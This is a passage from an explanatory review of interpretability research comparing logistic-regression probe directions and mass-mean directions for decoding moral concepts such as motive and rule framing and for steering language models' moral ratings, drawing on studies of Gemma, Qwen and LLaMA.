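# Moral probe directions that decode well but fail to steer model verdicts

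## What does it mean to decode a moral concept from a model, and to steer with it?

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and computes its next word from them. Researchers use these activations in two ways to study how a model handles moral concepts such as motive, harm or fairness. To decode a concept, they train a simple classifier to tell from the activations alone whether, for example, a text describes a kind act or a cruel one. To steer with a concept, they add a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs and measure whether its moral answer changes. Adding the vector that a classifier uses to pick out cruelty often changes the model's answers very little, even though one might expect it to push them towards cruelty.

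Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, give a clear example of a direction that decodes well but steers poorly in Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google. They wrote 70 everyday events, each in several versions that differ only in the sentence about the actor's motive. In one event, Tom tells his landlord that the upstairs tenant keeps a dog, which the lease forbids. In one version he worries about the dog, which is alone all day; in another he wants to get the tenant into trouble after an argument about noise. A classifier separated the texts in which the actor meant harm from the rest, even for events absent from its training data. Wu and Shi then tested steering on a different story, about a physician who reports a colleague's false billing. They added the classifier's direction to the activations at the point where Gemma rates the physician's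 wish to harm others, and the rating hardly changed. When they added the difference between the average activations of the harm texts and the kind texts, the rating moved in the direction they pushed, and moved further as they added more.

### The probe

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, 48 in Gemma 4 12B. At each token position it keeps a running vector, typically of several thousand numbers, which every layer reads from and adds to. This vector is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes transformers in these terms. From here on, an activation h means the residual stream at one layer and one token position. Wu and Shi used the last token of the prompt, where the model is about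 to produce its rating, so that the classifier and the rating draw on the same vector.

Decoding also needs texts with labels. Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, took theirs from ETHICS, a benchmark of short scenarios that covers duty, consequences, character, justice and commonsense morality. For each text one stores the activation h and a label y, which is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not. A logistic-regression probe is a weight vector w and a constant b, fitted so that

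P(y = 1 | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

comes out high for the texts with label 1 and low for the others. The score w·h + b is only a weighted sum of the coordinates of h, so the probe can do well only if a flat boundary more or less separates the two classes.

A probe is tested on held-out texts, which were not used to fit it. Wu and Shi held out whole events at a time, so the probe was never tested on an event it had been fitted on. Accuracy is the share of held-out texts that land on the correct side of the boundary. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't depend on a boundary, is the probability that a randomly chosen text with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen text without it. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 means perfect ordering. Wu and Shi analysed only layers with a held-out AUC of at least 0.8. Xu and colleagues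 report accuracies of about 95% for character and 84% for consequences in Llama-3.3-70B, though their later checks showed that the probes partly relied on surface features of the benchmark's templates.

One step in the fitting matters a great deal once somebody wants to steer. Some coordinates of the residual stream vary far more than others, so researchers commonly standardise them before training:

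zᵢ = (hᵢ − mᵢ) / sᵢ

Here mᵢ and sᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of coordinate i over the training activations. The probe learns weights for z, but the model runs on h. Substituting the definition of z into the score gives Σ (wᵢ/sᵢ) hᵢ plus a constant, so the probe direction has coordinates wᵢ/sᵢ in raw activation units.

That division can change the vector's direction substantially. If two coordinates each receive a weight of 1 after standardisation, and their standard deviations are 10 and 0.1, their raw weights are 0.1 and 10, so the probe direction points almost entirely along the coordinate with lower variance. Wu and Shi observed this in Gemma, where their probe direction concentrated on dimensions with low variance.

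### The mass-mean direction

The alternative involves no fitting. Take the mean activation of the texts with the concept, μ⁺, and subtract the mean activation of the texts without it, μ⁻:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Marks and Tegmark (2023) call a probe built on this vector a mass-mean probe in *The Geometry of Truth*, their study of how models represent true and false statements. The vector is also called the "difference in means".

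Many papers speak of "contrastive" directions, which sounds like a third method. In the usual recipe one collects n matched pairs, subtracts the activation of one member from that of the other, and averages the differences. But

(1/n) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻) = (1/n) Σ hᵢ⁺ − (1/n) Σ hᵢ⁻ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

and the pairing has dropped out. One could shuffle the partners at random and get exactly the same vector. "Contrastive" therefore describes how somebody built the data. The formula is that of the mass-mean direction.

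The vector depends on the data used to compute it. In Tom's event, the flat, the lease, the dog and the argument about noise occur in every version, so they contribute equally to both means and the subtraction cancels them. Bajwa and Poesio (2026) make this point about paired data in general in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*. If all the harm texts had been about landlords and all the kind ones about hospitals, the same subtraction would have produced a mixture of motive and housing. Matched pairs don't remove every unwanted difference, though. If the sentences about harm also tend to use angrier words, the vector will include that difference in wording.

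The probe direction and the mass-mean direction need not differ much. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares logistic-regression and mean-difference directions by their cosine, which is 1 for parallel vectors and 0 for perpendicular ones. For compassion the average over layers was 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model; for honesty it was 0.94 and 0.80. Wu and Shi's case lies at the other extreme. At layer 30 the means of the harm texts and the kind texts were 20.6 units apart, but along the probe direction they were only 0.07 apart. Dividing one by the other gives a cosine of about 0.003, very nearly a right angle. (The cause has to do with how activations vary among texts that share a label.)

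### Steering and the verdict

To steer with a vector v, one replaces the activation h during the model's run by

h′ = h + αv

and lets the remaining layers compute as usual. The number α sets the strength, and its sign sets which way the push goes. The formula leaves open where to push, and practice varies. Wu and Shi changed a single layer at the last token of the prompt. The experimenters in *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) added their vector at every token position of layer 40 while the model wrote. Bajwa and Poesio steered five neighbouring layers at once, and when they wanted the model's judgment of a dialogue they altered only the tokens of that dialogue and left the question alone. A failure to steer is thus always a failure at some particular place in the network.

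What should count as a change in the answer? A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so nobody has to wait for a Yes to flip into a No. For a two-way question the usual measure is the logit difference, where a logit is the raw score of a token before the model converts scores into probabilities:

logit(Yes) − logit(No) = log [P(Yes) / P(No)]

*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) plots a difference of this kind against steering strength and defines steerability as the slope of the best-fit line.

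For a rating scale, Wu and Shi computed the expected rating. They rescaled the probabilities of the digits to add up to 1, multiplied each digit by its rescaled probability, and summed the results. If the model gives 70% to the digit 1, 20% to 2 and 10% to 3, the expected rating is 1.4. If steering damages the model, it may put almost all its probability on tokens that are not digits, but the rescaling will still produce a plausible rating from the little that remains. Wu and Shi therefore excluded any rating for which the total probability on the digits, before rescaling, fell below 0.2.

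Neither number tells how large a shift is compared with what a real difference in the text would produce. For that, Marks and Tegmark use the normalised indirect effect. Let PD be P(TRUE) − P(FALSE), or P(YES) − P(NO) in Bajwa and Poesio's version. Write PD⁻ for its average over texts without the concept, PD⁺ for its average over texts with it, and PD* for its average over the texts without it when the experimenter steers them towards the concept. Then

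NIE = (PD* − PD⁻) / (PD⁺ − PD⁻)

Suppose a model averages −0.6 on kind acts and +0.4 on cruel ones when asked whether the act was cruel. The natural difference is 1.0, so if steering raises the average for kind acts to −0.35, the effect is 0.25, or a quarter of that difference. A value of 0 means that steering had no effect, 1 that it reproduced the whole difference, and a negative value that it moved the answer the wrong way. Values can also exceed 1, and Bajwa and Poesio measured 1.53 in one test with a strong push. The measure becomes unreliable when the model barely distinguishes the two classes without steering, because the denominator is then close to zero.

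A verdict is also distinct from conduct. Bajwa and Poesio had a second language model score the steered model's free-form replies, and in most of the tests those scores barely changed, even where the normalised indirect effect did.

### How hard to push

A comparison between two directions is meaningful only once α = 1 has been defined, and the literature uses at least three conventions. Some experimenters scale the vector to length 1, as in *From Behavior to Mechanism*. Some set one unit of α to one class gap, the distance between the two class means along the direction. Others use a fraction of the activation's length, or norm. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses norm fractions because norms vary so much with depth and between model families that one fixed α would be negligible at one site and overwhelming at another. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation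 Real?* (2026) also uses them, to compare models of different sizes.

The conventions differ widely in practice. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which uses a fear direction to steer a vision-language model's assessment of hazards, reports mean activation norms of about 244 to 391 in the relevant layers and differences between class means of 33 to 59. For a mass-mean direction in that model, α = 1 corresponds to the following.

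| Convention | Length of the push | In class gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Unit length | 1 | 0.02 to 0.03 |
| One class gap | 33 to 59 | 1 |
| One full activation norm | 244 to 391 | about 7 |

An experimenter who tried only the unit-length vector at α = 1 might conclude that the direction does nothing. Using the full norm instead would push the activations far outside their usual range, and the model might produce gibberish.

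The class gap has the clearest meaning. For a direction u of length 1, the gap is u·(μ⁺ − μ⁻), and a push of that size moves the average text without the concept to the score of the average text with it. Marks and Tegmark calibrate all their probes this way, and so do Bajwa and Poesio. But pushes that are equal in class gaps can differ greatly in raw length. In Wu and Shi's experiment, one gap was 20.6 units along the mass-mean direction and 0.07 along the probe direction, a ratio of nearly 300. A push of five gaps along the probe direction was therefore only 0.35 units long, and it shifted the rating by at most 7% of the difference between the model's ratings of harm texts and kind texts.

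It is fair to object that such a small push was unlikely to have much effect. Matching the raw lengths would not settle this, because 20.6 units along the probe direction is almost 300 class gaps, far beyond the score of any real text. In this case, pushing harder along the probe direction did not work either, and at ten class gaps towards harm Gemma stopped giving a digit. Still, a report of failed steering should state the strength in both class gaps and raw units.

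### Decodable, effective, used

Much of the confusion about these experiments comes from running together three claims.

- The information is decodable: a simple classifier can recover the concept from the activations of texts it has not met. Held-out accuracy or AUC is evidence for this.
- The direction changes the output: adding the vector at a stated place and strength moves the verdict. This is a claim about a vector, and a steering experiment tests it directly.
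- The model uses this variable: the network computes its verdict partly from the quantity that the direction is supposed to measure, so that changing the represented value alters the answer as a real change in the text would.

In Gemma, the motive for harm was decodable, but steering along the probe direction did not usefully change the rating. This doesn't show that the model doesn't use motive, since the mass-mean direction did move the rating. But the mass-mean result doesn't prove that the model uses motive either. A vector might raise the rating for malice simply by making everything in the story look worse. A large enough push along almost any vector also changes the output, and random vectors as long as the mass-mean one severely disrupted Gemma's answers. To be evidence that the model uses motive, steering has to move the right ratings by about the right amount and leave unrelated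 ones unchanged.

Researchers warned early on that decoding a property from a model does not show that the model uses it. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained a small neural network as a probe for parts of speech and got 97.3% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached 92.8% when they assigned each word a random label, so much of its success may have come from the probe memorising words (a linear probe managed only 71.2% on the random labels). Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, identified the disconnect between probe and model as a main limitation of the method, since the probe's training never involves the task the model performs. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether the language model BERT uses information about where phrases begin, which a linear probe had recovered with 85% accuracy. They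 deleted whatever such a probe could find of this information, and BERT still predicted words as well as before.

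## Do moral probe directions change moral judgments?

Wu and Shi wanted to explain a bias in how language models judge motives. When people read about a physician who reports a colleague's billing fraud, they suspect him of some self-interest and a little malice. Language models rate him lower on both and higher on concern for others. A model's internal representation of malice might be weaker than people's impression of it, or it might be just as strong but left out of the model's answer. To find out which, Wu and Shi compared probe readings of Gemma's activations with the rating Gemma was about to give. They then steered the activations to see whether the ratings changed accordingly.

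### Reading motives in a whistleblower story

The story comes from Franziska Brotzeller and colleagues, who had tested it on people. Dr Schmitt bills a health insurer for services nobody provided. Another physician, Dr Bauer, finds out and either keeps quiet or informs the hospital's compliance department, the authorities or a national newspaper. Gemma answered as a survey respondent of a given age, gender and student status, and rated 12 statements about Dr Bauer from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). Three statements covered each of four motives: duty ("wanted to do the right thing"), concern for others ("wanted to help others"), self-interest ("wanted to benefit themselves") and intent to harm ("wanted to humiliate others").

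When Dr Bauer reported the fraud, Gemma rated his concern for others 0.87 to 1.16 points higher than the human participants did, and his self-interest 0.87 to 1.24 points lower. It also gave lower ratings for intent to harm in all four conditions. Four Claude models showed the same general pattern.

Wu and Shi trained the probes on the 70 everyday events, each written in four versions, one per motive. Tom may worry about the dog, want to get the tenant into trouble, believe in respecting rules, or hope to move into the tenant's larger flat. Wu and Shi then added two versions of each harm text. One denies the motive ("He did not want to get the tenant into trouble") and counts as an example without intent to harm. The other denies a kind motive and then states the harmful one. With these in the training data, a probe can't succeed just by detecting words like "trouble". Volunteers who judged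 the motives in the four basic versions agreed with the intended label 98% of the time.

For each motive, a logistic regression at every third layer used standardised activations to identify the texts with that motive. The fit included an L2 penalty, which discourages large weights by adding the squared length of the weight vector to the quantity being minimised. A constant C, here 0.5, controls the penalty, and smaller values make it stronger.

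A layer entered the analysis only if its probe passed several checks. The probe had to reach an AUC of 0.8 on unseen events. Its readings were scaled so that 0 was the average for texts with the opposite motive and 1 was the average for texts that state the motive. Adding the irrelevant sentence "Dr Bauer did this on a Tuesday afternoon" had to change the reading by less than 0.2. For intent to harm, the reading also had to be below 0.5 after a sentence denying the intent was added. The harm probe passed at layers 27 to 45.

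The probe also responded when it should have, so it was a good probe by the usual standards of probing. When the story stated that Dr Bauer wanted to harm Dr Schmitt, the reading rose to between 0.90 and 1.01. When the story only gave him a reason for resentment, the reading rose by 0.24 and Gemma's rating rose by 0.20 on an equivalent scale.

On the original story, the readings and ratings for intent to harm were both low when Dr Bauer went to the compliance department or the authorities, and the readings matched the ratings within the margin of error. For duty, the readings were 0.69 and 0.66, while the ratings were 1.18 and 1.26. Wu and Shi conclude that Gemma represents little malice in a whistleblower and reports what it represents, but adds virtue when it answers. They note that a low reading means there is no linear signal along the probe's direction, not that Gemma has no information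 about malice. If Gemma computes its ratings from something else, the readings explain less about why it gives them, so whether the probe direction can change the rating also matters for their main result.

### Two directions at layer 30

The comparison used layer 30, the motive of intent to harm, and 20 simulated respondents per condition. Wu and Shi's mass-mean vector ran from the mean of the texts about concern for others to the mean of the harm texts, a distance of 20.6 units (one class gap). Steering by up to one class gap in either direction had a fairly specific effect. It changed Gemma's ratings of intent to harm but hardly changed its rating of Dr Bauer's wish to help others. At two class gaps, the effect was no longer specific, and the ratings for self-interest changed too.

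Two controls make this more convincing. The first was a vector built from the duty and self-interest texts, with any component along the harm direction removed and its length set to the same 20.6 units. It had the reverse effect, changing the rating for helping others but leaving the rating for harm nearly unchanged. The second control was five random vectors of the same length. With these, the total probability of the six digits dropped to between 3% and 5%, so Gemma had practically stopped answering the question. A push of 20.6 units is a large disturbance at this layer, and Gemma kept answering only when the push was in certain directions.

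Wu and Shi found that pushes of up to five class gaps along the probe direction, where one gap is only 0.07 units, barely changed Gemma's rating. Gemma put no probability on any digit when pushed ten or twenty gaps towards harm, or twenty gaps away from it.

The cosine between the two directions, about 0.003, is surprisingly small even compared with chance. Two random vectors in 4,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in size (1/√4,000), and the class means would be about 0.33 units apart along such a vector. The average harm text and the average kind text therefore differ less along the probe's direction than along most random directions. The probe can still distinguish harm texts from kind texts because the activations vary very little along its direction.

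It would be wrong to call the probe direction inert, however. Ten class gaps come to only 0.7 units. A mass-mean push almost thirty times as long left Gemma answering normally, while 0.7 units along the probe direction stopped it from answering at all. Later layers evidently respond to this direction, and strongly. What the experiment failed to find was a strength at which the harm rating changed substantially while Gemma still gave a usable answer. The reported strengths jump from five class gaps to ten, so there may be a narrow working range in between. The random vectors had the length of the mass-mean vector, so nobody knows whether a random push of 0.7 units would also have broken the model. (It seems unlikely, but it would be a cheap test.)

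The probe and the mass-mean vector also come from different contrasts. The probe was trained to separate harm texts from texts with any of the other three motives and from the versions that deny a wish to harm. The mass-mean vector contrasts harm only with concern for others. A difference in means can include the vocabulary of conflict, but a classifier that must distinguish "wanted to get the tenant into trouble" from "did not want to get the tenant into trouble" cannot rely on it. Some of the angle between the two vectors may come from this difference. A cleaner experiment would fit the probe to the same two groups of texts that define the mass-mean direction.

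### Moving the ratings to the human level

Wu and Shi then tested whether steering with mass-mean directions alone, at layer 33, could remove Gemma's bias. They paired duty with its opposite, intent to harm, and concern for others with its opposite, self-interest. They steered Gemma toward the two malevolent motives and away from the two benevolent ones until its average rating matched the human average.

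| Motive steered | Gemma's rating minus the human rating, before steering | Length of one class gap | Push that matched the human level, in class gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent to harm | −0.70 | 44.7 | 0.88, towards the motive |
| Self-interest | −0.89 | 44.9 | 0.92, towards the motive |
| Concern for others | +0.53 | 40.4 | 0.27, away from the motive |
| Duty | +0.37 | 34.6 | 0.90, away from the motive |

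All four ratings reached the human level or came within 0.02 points of it, and Gemma kept answering with digits throughout. Three of the ratings moved smoothly with the strength of the push. The duty rating hardly changed up to 0.8 class gaps, as its excess over human ratings fell only from 0.37 to 0.26 points. It then dropped steeply, to 0.80 points below the human level at one class gap. A mass-mean direction can therefore also look ineffective if an experimenter stops increasing the push too early.

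The pushes also affected motives they didn't target. A push towards intent to harm that corrected the harm rating also brought self-interest almost to the human level, and the reverse was also true. Wu and Shi describe the vectors as acting by valence, meaning that they shift good motives together or bad motives together. Matching the average reproduced the human pattern across the four versions of the story only for intent to harm.

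Valence doesn't explain all of the changes. Both pushes towards malevolent motives also raised the rating for concern for others, from 0.53 above the human level to 0.78 and 1.15 above it. Pushing away from concern for others lowered both malevolent ratings. If the vectors only made Dr Bauer look better or worse, each of these ratings should have moved in the opposite direction.

Another possibility is that the vectors partly encode the answer itself. The mean activations come from the position just before Gemma gives its rating, in prompts that include a statement about the motive in question. When the statement is about harm, Gemma is about to output a high digit if the text before it was a harm text and a low digit if it was a duty text. Subtracting the duty mean from the harm mean therefore leaves some "answer with a high number" in the vector, which would raise ratings for good and bad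 motives alike. This can't be the whole explanation, since the smaller pushes at layer 30 were more specific. *Echoes of Deeds* (2026), a study of how descriptions of past conduct affect a model's choices, controls for a related problem by steering once with a vector from morally positive histories and once with a matched vector from histories that are favourable but unrelated to morality. It counts only the difference between the two effects as moral. A similar control for Gemma could use texts on unrelated subjects that lead to high and low ratings.

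These results come from one open model with 12 billion parameters, and both preregistrations list the steering as exploratory. The probe direction was tested at only one layer and for one motive. Gemma rated *why* Dr Bauer acted, but was not asked whether he was right to do so. Someone can think that a whistleblower wanted revenge and still approve of the report, so the experiment doesn't show how either direction would affect judgments of right and wrong.

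### Earlier signs of the gap

A similar result had appeared three years before, in work that helped to popularise steering. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, looked for a direction for utility, roughly how good a situation is for the person in it. They took pairs of scenarios from the ETHICS benchmark, one with higher utility than the other, and ran them through LLaMA-2-Chat-13B. They obtained directions in five ways:

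- Logistic regression gives the weight vector of a classifier trained on labelled scenarios.
- Mean difference is the mass-mean direction.
- PCA (principal component analysis) gives the direction along which the activations vary most, without using labels.
- K-means sorts the activations into two clusters, also without labels, and subtracts one cluster's centre from the other's.
- Prompt difference subtracts the activation for the word "Hate" from the one for "Love".

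Each direction then went through three tests. *Correlation* was accuracy in classifying unseen scenarios. For *manipulation*, the experimenters cut 250 scenarios off in the middle and let the model continue each one twice, once with the direction added and once with it subtracted. A separate sentiment classifier scored the continuations, and the direction succeeded if the continuation steered towards high utility got the higher score. A useless direction would succeed about half the time. For *termination*, they removed the activations' component along the direction,

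h′ = h − (h·v / ‖v‖²) v

and measured how much accuracy fell.

Logistic regression had the highest accuracy of the five methods in the correlation test. But strengthening or suppressing its direction produced "little to no alteration in model behavior", and Zou and colleagues concluded that it had only identified a correlate of utility. Mean difference did best overall. PCA and K-means had substantial effects in all three tests without using labels. Prompt difference did well in the correlation and manipulation tests, but removing its direction barely reduced accuracy, so a direction can pass the manipulation test and still fail the termination test.

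The ordering is the same as in Gemma, and finding it in a different model with a different concept makes the Gemma result less likely to be a fluke. This result is weaker evidence about *moral* judgment, because the manipulation test used a sentiment classifier to measure whether a story continued in a more cheerful tone, and LLaMA never had to judge anything. A direction for pleasant language would have done well on this test. Mean difference may have an advantage if the high-utility scenarios also use more cheerful words.

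*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2025) found a milder gap for personal values. The researchers used the ten values in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as benevolence, tradition and power. They collected real user queries that touch on these values, had a model answer them, and had a second model label whether each answer expressed the value. They averaged activations over all tokens of each answer, and their main steering vector was the mass-mean direction between answers that expressed the value and answers that didn't. To test its effect, they gave the steered model Schwartz's questionnaire, which describes people and asks how similar the respondent is to each.

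Han and colleagues also trained logistic-regression probes to check their choice of vector. These probes reached an F1 score of about 0.95 (F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of positive cases found, and 1 is perfect). Their weight vectors still shifted the questionnaire scores, but less than the mass-mean vectors did. This suggests that the gap between decoding and steering comes in degrees, with Gemma's near-total failure at one end. Schwartz's values include hedonism and achievement, which aren't especially moral, so the result applies only partly to moral directions.

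### A probe direction that did shift verdicts

*Rule vs. Consequence* (Eugenie Shi, 2026; not the Shi who co-authored the Gemma study) also provides a clear case of a probe direction changing moral judgments. It examined whether models distinguish moral questions about rules from moral questions about outcomes, using scenarios from ETHICS and two other collections of everyday moral situations. Rule questions had the form "Given the social rule that [norm], is this action acceptable?", and outcome questions had the form "Considering the outcomes and effects on those involved, is this action acceptable?" For both framings, the correct answers were split evenly between acceptable and unacceptable.

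Shi trained one logistic-regression probe to recognise the framing and another to recognise polarity, meaning whether the correct answer permits or prohibits the act. At layer 10 of Qwen2.5-7B, both classified the test items perfectly. An item's score on the framing direction barely predicted its polarity, and vice versa. Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave similar results.

The steering experiment added or subtracted 60 units of the framing direction at the last token of the prompt and measured the log-odds of "acceptable" against "unacceptable". For questions with a rule framing and a permissive answer, the log-odds shifted by 2.03 on average. An increase of that size multiplies the odds by about 7.6. The effect size, measured as Cohen's d (the average shift divided by the standard deviation of the shifts), was 1.03.

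| Direction | Framing of the question | Correct answer | Push | Mean shift in log-odds | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | Rule | Acceptable | +60 | +2.03 | 1.03 |
| Framing | Rule | Unacceptable | +60 | +2.88 | 1.66 |
| Framing | Consequence | Acceptable | −60 | −0.64 | −0.40 |
| Framing | Consequence | Unacceptable | −60 | −1.38 | −1.14 |
| Polarity | Rule | Acceptable | +60 | +1.11 | 1.06 |
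| Polarity | Consequence | Acceptable | +60 | −0.41 | −0.29 |

These effects are substantial, unlike the near-zero result in Gemma. Shi also rewrote questions from the consequence framing to the rule framing, which changed the log-odds by about as much as steering did. But the steering effects are less impressive than they look from the values of d, for several reasons.

Random vectors also shifted the log-odds substantially. At a strength of 40, the framing direction shifted them by an average of 1.72 in absolute value, while two random vectors of the same length shifted them by 0.78 and 0.64, or 45% and 37% as much. With only two random vectors tested, it's hard to say whether others would come close to the framing direction's 1.72.

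The shifts also changed few verdicts. Qwen gave "acceptable" a probability below 10% on 59% of the items, so even a large change in log-odds may leave it below 50%. For example, multiplying the odds by 7.6 raises a probability of 5% to only 29%. Overall accuracy rose from 61.3% to 65.0%.

A more serious problem is that the paper's results conflict on the direction of the effect for questions with a rule framing. The main results show that adding 60 units along the framing direction at layer 10 makes Qwen more likely to accept acts in these questions. In the results by layer, the same addition at the same layer has an average effect of −1.08 on the permissive items and −0.08 on the prohibitive ones. For questions with a consequence framing, the signs are compatible. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The framing direction very likely changes Qwen's answers, but which way it moves them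 is somewhat uncertain.

Shi argues from ten pairs of conflicting questions that the effect isn't just a general push towards "acceptable". In one pair, a doctor has a single dose of a drug, and a 70-year-old was on the waiting list before a 10-year-old. First come, first served favours the older patient, while life-years saved favours the child. Steering raised accuracy on the rule questions from 40% to 70%, a change of three answers, but changed no answers to the consequence questions. However, the log-odds on the consequence questions moved just as much (+2.61), and the answers stayed the same because Qwen was already confident. A general push towards "acceptable" could also produce that pattern if Qwen gave nearly even odds on some of the rule questions and strongly favoured "unacceptable" in the others.

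The framing probe may have learned wording more than moral reasoning. A classifier that only counted words and word pairs also scored 100% on the test items, since the questions follow fixed templates. On 32 new items with different phrasing, the probe's accuracy fell to 59.4%, above the word counters (50.0% and 43.8%) but below a hand-written list of keywords (75.0%). Removing the two directions from the activations at layer 10 had almost no selective effect on Qwen's judgments. Shi therefore claims only that the framing direction is sufficient to shift judgments, not that it is necessary.

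### Why the two experiments disagree

Both experiments added a logistic-regression direction at the last token of a moral question. In one, the answer barely shifted until the model broke down, while in the other it shifted a good deal.

| | Wu and Shi | Shi |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemma 4 12B | Qwen2.5-7B, compressed to 4 bits per weight |
| Concept | Intent to harm | Rule or consequence framing |
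| Training data | 1,260 prompts, varied motive sentences | 720 prompts, templated questions |
| Penalty | L2, C = 0.5 | L2, C = 1.0 |
| Conversion to raw units | Divide by standard deviations | Divide by standard deviations |
| Layer | 30 of 48 | 10 of 28 |
| Strength | Up to 0.35 units without breakdown | 60 units, 14% of the activation norm |
| Measure | Expected rating from 1 to 6 | Log-odds of "acceptable" |
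| Mass-mean direction for comparison | Yes | No |

Some of these differences can't explain much of the disagreement. Both experiments convert the directions to raw units in the same way, so the disagreement doesn't come from undoing the standardisation in only one of them. The penalties are more similar than they appear, because the usual software multiplies C by a loss summed over all training examples. The penalty's relative strength therefore depends roughly on C times the number of examples, and that product is 630 for Gemma and 720 for Qwen. The layers are at different relative depths, but in both models 18 layers remained to process the change. The framing direction also had significant effects at every layer from 6 to 15 in Qwen, so its success didn't depend on choosing one particular layer.

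The choice of layer could still matter for Gemma, where the probe direction was tested only at layer 30. A layer where a concept is easy to decode may not be a good layer for steering. Shi picked layer 10 because it best separated the two framings. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), which steers models along directions for moral concerns such as care and loyalty, instead picks the layer by how consistently the output responds as the steering vector is made stronger. Searching Gemma's layers this way would show whether the probe directions fail only at layer 30.

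The strength of the push is a more plausible explanation, but it can't be the whole one. The largest push along Gemma's probe direction that left the model working was 0.35 units, or 1.7% of the distance between the class means, while Qwen tolerated 60 units along its own. If Gemma's push had merely been too small, a larger one should have worked, but it caused a breakdown instead. The main difference is therefore how large a push each model tolerated along its probe direction.

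Shi reports that after steering, 94.2% of the coordinates were within three standard deviations of their usual mean, and takes this as a sign that the activations stayed within their normal range. But for normally distributed values, the figure would be 99.7%. About 208 of the 3,584 coordinates were outside that range, when only about 10 would be expected. Some of the framing direction's effect may therefore come from pushing a minority of coordinates to values that are rare in Qwen, which would also fit with the sizeable effects of random vectors.

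The data probably matter too. Qwen's two classes differed in the same few phrases every time, so the difference between them was large and consistent compared with other variation in the data. A classifier trained on such data may end up closer to the mass-mean direction, because the most obvious difference between the classes also separates them reliably. Gemma's probe had to find what 70 different sentences about harm have in common and reject sentences that deny harm in almost the same words, so it may have had to rely on much subtler signals. This is a guess, but computing the angle between the probe and mass-mean directions in Qwen would be an easy way to check it.

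The choice of measure may have made Gemma's probe direction look somewhat weaker than it was. When the model is almost certain of its answer, the expected rating barely changes even if the log-odds shift substantially. If Gemma gives 99% to the digit 1 and 1% to the digit 2, raising the log-odds of 2 by one unit moves the expected rating only from 1.01 to about 1.03. On Qwen's log-odds scale, the same change would count as 1.0. But the mass-mean direction moved Gemma's expected rating easily, so the measure can't explain the difference between Gemma's two directions.

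The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because the Qwen experiment didn't include a mass-mean vector. A probe direction can shift a verdict much less efficiently than the mass-mean direction would, as with the personal values studied by Han and colleagues. The Qwen result, however, rules out the general claim that logistic-regression directions never steer moral judgments.

The probe and mass-mean directions don't have to be nearly perpendicular for moral concepts. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained probes for six kinds of moral concern, including care, fairness and loyalty, in the small open model OLMo-2 1B. Their cosines with the corresponding mass-mean directions averaged between 0.67 and 0.72, an angle of roughly 45 degrees. With such a probe, a push of one class gap would be about 70% as long as the mass-mean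 vector, compared with 0.3% in Gemma. Unlike the Gemma set-up, this one averaged activations over the whole text and didn't standardise them before training, and these differences could matter. The paper compared the two directions only on angle and classification, so it doesn't show which would steer better.

A possible drawback of mass-mean directions is that they overlap more than probe directions. In the first layer, the mass-mean directions for the six concerns had an average cosine of 0.41 with one another, compared with 0.22 for the probe directions. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that differences in means capture more of what moral texts have in common, while probes capture more of what distinguishes one concern from neutral text. If the same holds in Gemma, it would help explain why pushing along the direction for one motive also changed the ratings for the others.

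## Is the gap found for truth, deception and other concepts?

Researchers first compared probe directions with mass-mean directions in work on truthfulness. Truth is easier to label reliably than morality, because hardly anyone disputes facts such as Tokyo being in Japan.

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tried to make LLaMA-7B give fewer false answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. For each attention head, a component that carries information from one token position to another, they trained a logistic-regression probe to tell true answers from false ones. The best probe was right 83.3% of the time. They then selected the heads with the most accurate probes and added a direction to each one's output while the model wrote.

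The score multiplies truthfulness by informativeness, so a model gains nothing by replying "no comment" to everything. LLaMA scored 30.5% without steering, 31.2% when steered along random directions, 34.8% along the probes' weight vectors and 42.3% along the mass-mean directions. Li and colleagues also tried contrast-consistent search, which needs no labels and looks for a direction along which a statement and its negation lie far apart. Steering along that direction gave a score of 33.4%.

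The probe directions raised the score by 4.3 points, compared with 11.8 for mass-mean directions. The choice of heads can't explain the difference, because Li and colleagues chose them by probe accuracy, which should, if anything, have favoured the probes. But the directions and the test questions both came from TruthfulQA, so a direction could have raised the score by picking up something peculiar to that benchmark.

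### True and false statements in LLaMA-2

To avoid that problem, Marks and Tegmark computed directions from one kind of statement and tested them on another. They used two of Meta's LLaMA-2 models, with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters.

Marks and Tegmark first used activation patching to choose which activations to steer. They ran a model on a prompt that ended with a true statement about Toronto being in Canada and stored the activations. Then they ran it on the same prompt with Chicago in place of Toronto, swapped in the stored activations one at a time, and measured how far each swap moved the answer from FALSE towards TRUE. Three groups of activations mattered. The first was at the name of the city, and the second was at the last token of the prompt, where the model was already producing its answer. The third was at the final word and the full stop of the statement. They suspected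 that the model stored the statement's truth in this third group, and they steered those activations.

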